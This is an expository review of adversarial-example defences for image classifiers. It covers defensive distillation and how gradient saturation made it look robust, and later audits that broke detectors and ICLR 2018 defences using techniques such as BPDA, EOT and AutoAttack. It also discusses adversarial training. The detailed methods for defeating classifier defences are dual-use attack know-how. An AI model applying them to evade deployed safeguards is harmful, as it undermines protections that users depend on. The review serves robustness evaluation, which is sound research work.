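*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* concluded that, with the logits held fixed, a higher temperature always makes the softmax output less sensitive to changes in the input, because the derivative has a factor of $1/T$ and the logits are divided by $T$ inside the exponentials. This is wrong for confident predictions. If two classes have logits 10 apart and the gap narrows slightly, the losing class's probability rises at a rate of about 0.000045 per unit at $T=1$, 0.02 at $T=10$ and 0.0025 at $T=100$. At $T=1$ the softmax is almost flat at a gap of 10, and dividing the logits by a higher $T$ moves the prediction to a steeper part of the curve.

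The argument has another gap, because the temperature returns to 1 in the last step. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the lower sensitivity would remain in the weights, but said that this needed further formal analysis. They also noted that the training objective in step 3 is lowest when the distilled network reproduces the teacher exactly. A perfectly trained distilled network would therefore be no more robust than the teacher, so they attributed the improvement they saw to training being only approximate.

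### The evidence for the defence

Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, which made 900 attacks per network. JSMA could change up to 112 input values, about 14% of an MNIST image. They repeated the test at several training temperatures:

| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
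| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images, which at $T=20$ fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with the one-step attack FGSM. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, FGSM fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of images and a network distilled at $T=100$ on fewer than 1.5%.

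Some of the original measurements already pointed to a problem. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the gradients that JSMA uses. This average was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 after distillation at $T=100$. They took this as a sign of a smoother network. But the smallest positive number their 32-bit arithmetic could represent is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so on most images nearly every gradient must have been zero or close to that limit.

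The confidence scores fit the same explanation. Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability that the CIFAR-10 network gave to the correct class, counting misclassified images as zero. At $T=20$ the average was 81.06% and the network classified 81.39% of images correctly, so it must have given its correct answers an average probability of about 99.6%, compared with roughly 89% at $T=1$. Larger logits alone can produce this confidence without moving the boundaries between classes.

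They also tried replacing the teacher's probabilities with fixed soft labels, 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the defence worked because the teacher's probabilities contain information about how classes resemble each other. The size of the logits explains the result equally well, since training on fixed soft labels does not push the logits to become many times larger.

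### Saturation of the softmax

Carlini and Wagner attributed the large logits to the softmax temperature used in training. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can reach the same probabilities only by making the logits about 100 times larger. To check this, they summed the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T=100$.

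Setting the temperature back to 1 after training removes the division but leaves the logits large. Suppose an ordinary network has two plausible classes with logits 10 apart. The less likely class gets a probability of about $4.5\times10^{-5}$, which still gives an attacker a usable gradient. A network distilled at $T=100$ needs a gap of 1,000 to produce the same probability during training. At $T=1$, that gap makes the probability about $10^{-434}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, any gap above about 104 already gives a probability of exactly zero, so its gradient is zero too.

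An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner say this is why L-BFGS, DeepFool and FGSM failed on distilled networks. It also explains the original JSMA results. The defence's designers told Carlini and Wagner that they had tested distilled networks with JSMA-F, the version based on softmax probabilities. The logits varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 457, so some images probably still had usable gradients, which could be why JSMA-F did not fail completely.

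JSMA-Z uses the logits directly, so saturation does not affect it, but it also failed. It selects pixels that raise the target's logit while lowering the sum of the others, which gives every logit equal weight. It may therefore reject a change that raises the target's logit by 10 because the change also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of becoming the label. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 does not affect the label, whereas lowering the highest logit from 10 to 0 can change it.

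According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation makes this weakness worse by multiplying the logits by $T$. Scaling alone cannot explain the effect, because if every logit were exactly 100 times larger, all of JSMA-Z's scores would grow by the same factor and it would choose the same pixels. Distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, perhaps by making those of very unlikely classes vary more, but Carlini and Wagner did not measure this.

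### Dividing the logits by the temperature

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence with a small modification of JSMA, described in the short note *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the distilled network's logits by $T$ before applying the softmax, and used the gradients of the resulting probabilities. The division makes the gradients usable without changing the order of the logits, so every image keeps its label and any adversarial example found this way also fools the original network.

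The attack also differed from JSMA in two other ways. It altered one pixel at a time instead of a pair, and it chose pixels by the difference between the effect on the target and the total effect on the other classes, instead of their product. The second change should make almost no difference. Probabilities add up to 1, so any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes, and both rules pick the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest, apart from rounding errors. The attack succeeded mainly because of the division by $T$.

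At $T=100$, the modified attack turned 96.4% of MNIST images into the chosen wrong class, changing 36.4 of the 784 pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures Carlini and Wagner tried between 1 and 100. Against an ordinary network it succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They point out that they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, so this does not prove that distillation makes a network easier to fool. But it does show that the 0.45% success rate that had made the defence look strong greatly understated how easily distilled networks can be fooled.

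The same correction makes L-BFGS work on distilled networks. In their longer paper from August 2016, Carlini and Wagner report that the attacker can either divide the logits by $T$ or replace the usual loss with a difference of logits.

### The C&W attacks on distilled networks

The C&W attacks need no such correction, because they minimise a difference of logits and never use the softmax. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the correct class led by 5 and the nearest adversarial example was at distance 1. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises the lead to 500 and the gradient to (300, 400), but the nearest adversarial example stays at distance 1. The only change the attack needs is in the weight $c$ on the label term, whose minimum falls from 0.4 to 0.004, and the attack already searches for $c$.

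Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at $T=100$ with the same design that Papernot and colleagues had used. All three C&W attacks succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the target was the hardest class to reach. These are the mean distances for a target class chosen at random:

| Data and distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
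| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". They report that the L0 and L2 attacks performed slightly worse on distilled networks and the L∞ attack performed about equally well. This fairly summarises the MNIST results but not the CIFAR-10 results, where the attacker needed changes nearly twice as large under both L2 and L∞. For the hardest target class on CIFAR-10, the mean L∞ distance doubled from 0.019 to 0.038.

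The larger changes are still small. An L∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6 of the 255 steps in a colour value, which is within the 8/255 budget that researchers now commonly use for CIFAR-10. Under L2, the mean distance to the easiest wrong class was 0.36, also below the usual budget of 0.5. A defence that forces attackers to make these larger changes may have some use, but it is far weaker than one that stops 95% of attacks.

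It is also possible that the search was less successful on the distilled networks, since a measured distance is only an upper bound on the true one. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, gives some evidence against this. It uses only the label that a network outputs, not gradients, so saturation cannot affect it. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

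Brendel and colleagues trained ordinary and distilled networks with Carlini and Wagner's code. With distillation, the median squared distance rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. Taking square roots gives increases in distance of about 8% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 increase is probably real, at least for networks trained this way. Brendel and colleagues describe the distances as fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness, which again fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10.

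Neither team explains the difference between the datasets. Overfitting may be the cause. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of new ones, so soft labels had more overfitting to correct there than on MNIST, where the network classified 99.5% of new images correctly. Training several networks of each kind would show whether the increase is larger than the normal variation between training runs.

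### Temperature and distance

If higher training temperatures made networks more robust, the nearest adversarial examples would be further from the original inputs. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. Their own version of JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the mean distance to the adversarial examples found by the C&W L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

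This is the clearest evidence that the original results measured the weakness of JSMA. Across the same range of temperatures, the defence improved only against the attack that depended on the softmax or on the relative sizes of the logits. The result also makes it unlikely that temperature caused the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST. Soft labels might have caused it, since the networks trained at $T=1$ used them too, or it might be chance. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10, where the increase was much larger.

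### Attacks made on another network

An attacker can avoid the distilled network's gradients by building adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner did this on MNIST, varying κ, the minimum margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit. Nearly all the images transferred to a network distilled at $T=100$ when κ was 40, whereas a κ of 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

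The distilled network was therefore somewhat harder to fool this way, but not enough to protect it. Raising κ makes the attack more reliable but normally requires a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner do not report how much larger. They recommend the test for any new defence because it still works when the defended network has no useful gradients.

Papernot and McDaniel, who helped design defensive distillation, found the same weakness with their co-authors in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). In their method, the attacker trains a substitute network by repeatedly generating new images near the existing ones and asking the target network to label them. The team distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these networks, but it succeeded at every temperature when they used the substitute to create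 the adversarial images.

They suggested that distillation reduces gradients close to the training images, while the undistilled substitute still has the gradients that FGSM needs. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes from this that, in general, attackers can use images made on another network to evade a defence that interferes with their search but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

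Attacks that use only labels also succeed against defensive distillation, and they don't need a substitute model. The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image in one test on an ImageNet network, which could make it impractical against a service that limits queries or charges for them. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) needs fewer queries because it estimates the direction of the boundary from batches of labels. Defensive distillation had little effect on how many queries HopSkipJumpAttack needed.

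### An unexplained result for FGSM

One result does not fit the saturation account. Dividing the logits by $T$ should restore FGSM's gradients as it did for L-BFGS, but Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still stopped FGSM. They give no figures and say they could not explain the result. The source they cite appears to be Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 report, which describes ordinary FGSM and does not mention dividing the logits.

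*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple targeted version of the gradient sign attack does get past defensive distillation. It attributes this to the attack being targeted, and says that the sophistication of the C&W attack was not what mattered. The mathematics partly supports this. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss for the correct label $y$ and for a target label $t$ are

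$$\nabla(-\log F_y) = \sum_i F_i \nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_y, \qquad \nabla(-\log F_t) = \sum_i F_i \nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_t.$$

On a saturated network, $F_y$ is almost exactly 1 and the other probabilities are almost zero. The gradient for the correct label is then $\nabla Z_y - \nabla Z_y$, which is zero, so an untargeted attack has no gradient to use. The gradient for the target is $\nabla Z_y - \nabla Z_t$, which is the gradient of a logit difference and does not vanish. A targeted attack can use it if the software computes the loss directly from the logits. If the software instead computes $F_t$ first, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm, the result is infinite and the gradient is useless.

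This could explain why a simple targeted attack works on one implementation and fails on another. It does not explain Carlini and Wagner's observation, because dividing the logits by $T$ should also prevent the rounding problem. FGSM is a weak targeted attack anyway, and reached a random target only 42% of the time on their ordinary MNIST network. Robustness is not a good explanation for the failures, because images that FGSM made on a substitute network fooled distilled ones.

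### Extended defensive distillation

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence, both with images crafted on other networks and with optimisation-based attacks. They agreed that it had removed the gradients used by attacks such as FGSM and JSMA but had not reduced the network's errors. Their new version removes the cause of the saturation by keeping $T=1$ throughout instead of using a high temperature.

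Papernot and McDaniel's revised version of defensive distillation still trains one network on labels derived from another, but the new labels include a measure of the first network's uncertainty. They ran each training image through the first network 20 times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measured how much the logits varied. They gave the distilled network an extra class for outliers. Each image's label divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, and the outlier class's share grows with the uncertainty, up to 0.9. An image with half the maximum uncertainty therefore gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. They also added a term to the training loss to deal with very small perturbations.

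They tested this version on MNIST only. The defended network classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and marked fewer than 1% of them as outliers. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% of adversarial images made with a fast gradient attack, 92.2% of those made with JSMA, and 96.0% of those made with an optimisation-based attack that follows Carlini and Wagner's approach. The defended network handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA images correctly when the L2 distance was below 4, either by restoring the original label or by choosing the outlier class. The optimisation-based attack still succeeded for some settings, with κ between 2 and 2.5.

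Papernot and McDaniel also checked whether the defence only hid the network's gradients. If it did, images made on another network should fool the defended network more often than images made on the defended network itself. The two kinds of image fooled it at similar rates, whether or not the other network was defended. This is better evidence than the original defence had, but they describe their evaluation as preliminary, and they ran the two slower attacks on fewer images. They also do not describe an attack designed to avoid the outlier class, which an attacker who knew about the defence would try first. It remains unclear whether the extended version would survive such an attack, and whether either version of defensive distillation has a role in the robust-training methods of 2025 and 2026.

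## What repeated tests of published defences found

Defensive distillation might have failed because of its particular design. To find out how common such failures are, researchers have re-attacked published defences in batches. These audits can prove that a defence fails, but not that a defence is secure because it withstood the attacks tried.

### Ten ways of detecting adversarial examples

By 2017 some researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten methods described in the first seven papers to propose detectors. They could not get the code for seven of the methods, even after asking, so they wrote their own versions.

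Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. To show this, Carlini and Wagner only had to replace the weak attacks in the original tests with their own L2 attack. One detector, which examines a network's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks such as FGSM. It caught only 81% of those made with the L2 attack, and it wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

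For an attacker who knows the detector's weights, they merged the classifier and the detector into a single network with one extra class, "adversarial". The logit of that class is

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_i Z_F(x)_i,$$

where $Z_F$ are the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an image. If the highest ordinary logit is 10, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class 15, and "adversarial" wins. A score of −0.5 gives it 5, and it loses. An attack that makes the merged network choose a wrong ordinary class therefore fools the classifier and the detector together. Against one MNIST detector this always worked, at a mean L2 distance of 2.31 compared with 2.05 for the unprotected network.

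Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against this attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the distance to the adversarial examples, rather than by accuracy under a set perturbation budget. One apparent success depended on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always black. Attacks tend to lighten these pixels slightly, so a statistical test can detect the change. The same test detected no difference on CIFAR-10.

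The detector that held up best runs the network many times, each time switching off a random selection of units, and flags images whose predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images, so a test that ended there would have made the defence look effective. The detector's score depends on probabilities, so again no single weight $c$ suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner then averaged the logit-based loss over several copies of the network with random units switched off, and 98% of attacks succeeded. The mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible.

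### The white-box defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the methods from all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. One of the methods was a detector that its designers had not put forward as a defence. Each attack used the threat model that the method's designers had chosen.

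The defences varied widely. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image back towards typical ones before classifying it. Another defence transforms the image, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. In the table, the CIFAR-10 budget is 0.031 in L∞ for every defence except cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015.

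| Defence | Data | Claimed robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
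| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |

The table leaves out three methods. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units at random, fell to 0% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced the detector to 5% without adapting an attack to it, because it missed adversarial images that the classifier labelled with high confidence. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, kept 55% on MNIST.

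Athalye and colleagues count six defences as completely broken and one, Defense-GAN, as partially broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes all seven as circumvented, which obscures the fact that Defense-GAN kept some of its robustness. The other two defences tested both use adversarial training, and their robustness claims held up.

### Three causes of gradient masking and their remedies

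All seven failures involved gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the attacker has no useful gradients for finding them. Distilled networks acquire this property in training, whereas the design of these seven defences causes it. Athalye and colleagues call this second kind of masking obfuscated gradients and describe three causes.

Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight levels, a tiny change to the image usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unaltered to compute its output, but when computing the gradient, replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences clean up an image with a function $g$ whose output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat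 $g$ as if it changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute. With ten levels, a pixel value of $x = 0.66$ becomes 1111110000, where entry $k$ is 1 if $x > k/10$. To compute gradients, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry with the ramp $\min(\max(x-k/10,0),1)$, which has a slope of 1 wherever the entry is 1. The forward pass must still use the actual encoding. When they used smooth substitutes there too, the attacks on some defences became many times weaker or failed completely.

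Random defences cause a different problem. The resizing defence scales a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 and pads it at random to 331×331. A gradient computed for one random choice may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random choices $t_1,\dots,t_n$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

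If the random choices are independent, averaging 40 gradients cuts the random error by a factor of about six. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the resizing defence's accuracy to zero, although its designers had called an attack over so many random choices "computationally impossible". They did this even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

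The last cause is a long chain of computation, such as a loop $g$ that adjusts the image step by step before the network classifies it. The gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.8, it shrinks to about $2\times10^{-10}$ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 80 million times. An attacker can avoid the loop by reparameterisation, which means writing the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and searching over $z$. Since $g(h(z))=h(z)$, the gradient no longer has to pass through $g$.

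There is less evidence for this third remedy than for the other two. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among its outputs, which would defeat a perfect version of the defence. The real version's imperfect search for the closest output altered those images, so they switched to BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend.

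An evaluator can look for gradient masking before designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
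- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding already contained one of these signs. Images made on a different network lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Another defence, which combines many networks through an error-correcting code, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.5. Its true robust accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10%, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves the network with identical inputs for ten equally common classes.

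### Thirteen defences whose designers knew about adaptive attacks

After these audits, designers began to attack their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were more robust, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences, choosing only one where several used the same idea, and reported on every defence they selected.

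They circumvented all thirteen, at least in part. Twelve of the thirteen teams of designers replied and confirmed the results. These six defences have comparable figures on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01:

| Defence | How it works | Earlier robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their lower-ranked predictions | 48.4% | 0% |
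| Error-correcting codes | Combines many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |
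| Mixup inference | Averages predictions over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |

Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques. Ensemble diversity's designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points cut it to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and follows the class boundary back towards the original.

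In other cases the designers had run the search properly but optimised the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. It could do so by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, so even a perfect optimiser could fail to fool the defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time, raised its score relative to the others until it was the highest, and only then raised it further to avoid rejection.

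Their results also show that an extra defence can make adversarial training worse. ME-Net reached 32%, while the same network design reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Adding k-winners-take-all removed almost all of the robustness. In 2018, adversarial training had reached 30% with thermometer encoding and 47% without it. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack used during training. If the added component blocks that attack, the network trains on images that are not close to the worst case and does not learn to resist stronger attacks.

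Mixup inference failed less severely. It added almost nothing to the robust accuracy of its underlying network, which was 42.5% without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues stress that they were testing evaluations, and that some of the underlying ideas may have merit. For instance, they found that training an ordinary network on ME-Net's reconstructed images gave it a small amount of robustness that their attacks could not remove.

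### AutoAttack and what a fixed test can miss

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a fixed test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They intended it as a minimum test that every new defence should pass, and it has no settings for a designer to choose badly.

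Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The step starts at twice the budget. At set points in the run, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best image so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y}{Z_{\text{1st}} - Z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

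The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the ratio is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so the inflated logits that protected distilled networks from older attacks don't affect it. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn as the target.

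The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an input across a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes.

This variety matters because each attack can fail badly on its own. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the version based on logit ratios brought it to 0%. On a k-winners-take-all network, FAB did not change the classification of any correctly classified image to a wrong one, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

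Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, from recent conference papers. In all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. The median drop was about 4 points in their main table of 46 networks. One network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, below that of the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which it had reportedly outperformed.

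Results on k-winners-take-all support the warning about fixed tests, since AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5%, while Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%. But tailored attacks are not always stronger. On ME-Net with adversarial training, a version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness reduced accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% for Tramèr and colleagues' attack, although the two teams may have tested different versions of the network.

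Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the RobustBench leaderboard, which relies on AutoAttack, excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. Adaptive attacks often break such defences, and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. Excluding them makes the rankings more trustworthy but leaves out many of the designs that failed in 2018. The fixed test can also overestimate the robustness of eligible networks, as the adapted attack on MeanSparse showed.

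### How defences come to be audited

The high failure rates do not show what share of all defences would fail. Only the 2018 audit covered every defence of one kind from one conference, and it included just nine papers. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not provide an estimate of the general failure rate. Croce and Hein could test only networks they could obtain or retrain, and several designers did not reply or could not supply a model. Defences with working code may be better or worse than average.

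Many published defences are never audited because their code is too hard to get working. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) identified 211 papers that proposed distinct defences and had public code. They got the code from only 46 to work. The rest failed to run mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

The published record is probably also biased towards defences that failed. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also observe that academics do not usually treat breaking one defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to present a weakness that many defences share. A researcher who fails to break a defence has even less to publish.

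The auditors also overlap, since Carlini took part in the audits of 2017, 2018 and 2020. This is less of a concern because adversarial examples are easy to check, and because Croce and Hein, a separate team using an automatic method, found the same pattern of overstated claims. The audits also provide little evidence about certified defences.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training survived every one of these audits with most of its claimed robustness. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it, the method chooses the network's weights θ to solve

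$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; J_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximisation attacks training image $x_i$ by searching for the allowed change $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on it. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those attacked images. Ordinary training is the special case where ε is zero.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. For each small batch of images, training runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights once using the attacked images, and discards those images. It has to attack the original images again the next time it uses them, because the network has changed. Huang and colleagues follow a common CIFAR-10 recipe with a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. Together, these steps can move a pixel by 20/255, enough to cross the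 whole allowed range of 16/255.

During adversarial training, each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. With ten steps, each image takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below what Madry and colleagues had claimed for their defence. They also say that the original evaluation had checked for all five signs of gradient masking. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. These results are good evidence, though not proof, that the defence's robustness is real.

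Cascade adversarial training was the other defence whose claim held up in 2018, but it had claimed little robustness. It trains on images made by attacking an earlier network, together with one-step attacks, which take little computation. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Madry and colleagues' method exceeds 70%.

The training objective can also treat accuracy and robustness separately. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, minimises

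$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[J_\theta(x_i,y_i) + \beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x_i)\,\|\,F(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change within the budget that alters the network's output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the output probabilities differ. The weight β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

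Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6 the total is about 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence. Madry and colleagues' objective uses only the attacked image and gives $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. The divergence in TRADES does not use the correct label, so it rewards a network for keeping its prediction steady even when that prediction is wrong.

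In Croce and Hein's tests, the TRADES network had 53.08% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy, while Madry and colleagues' network had 44.04% and 87.14%. The TRADES network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.35 points lower than its designers had reported. These are single networks from different teams, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the loss function.

Adversarial training has drawbacks besides the extra computation. Athalye and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 95% clean accuracy, about 8 points more than Madry and colleagues' robust one. Robustness to L∞ changes gives only limited protection against attacks that use another distance measure. Huang and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall during training while the training loss keeps improving. Researchers have reduced this problem,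 most effectively by adding large numbers of generated images to the training set.

In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still listed the method's weaknesses as poor scaling to large networks, dependence on one threat model and lower accuracy on clean inputs. Even so, Huang and colleagues report that every competitive network on RobustBench relies on the method.

### Purification and other recent defences

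Many recent alternatives use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Diffusion purification adds random noise to an incoming image, intended to mask the attacker's change, and then uses the diffusion model to clean the image before an ordinary network classifies it. Its appeal is that the classifier needs no adversarial training.

The design combines randomness with a long chain of computation, two of the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Huang and colleagues cite adaptive attacks from 2024 that exploited the reliance on randomness. They also tested a related defence, which trains a simple classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. Its robust accuracy fell substantially when they averaged over its randomness with EOT.

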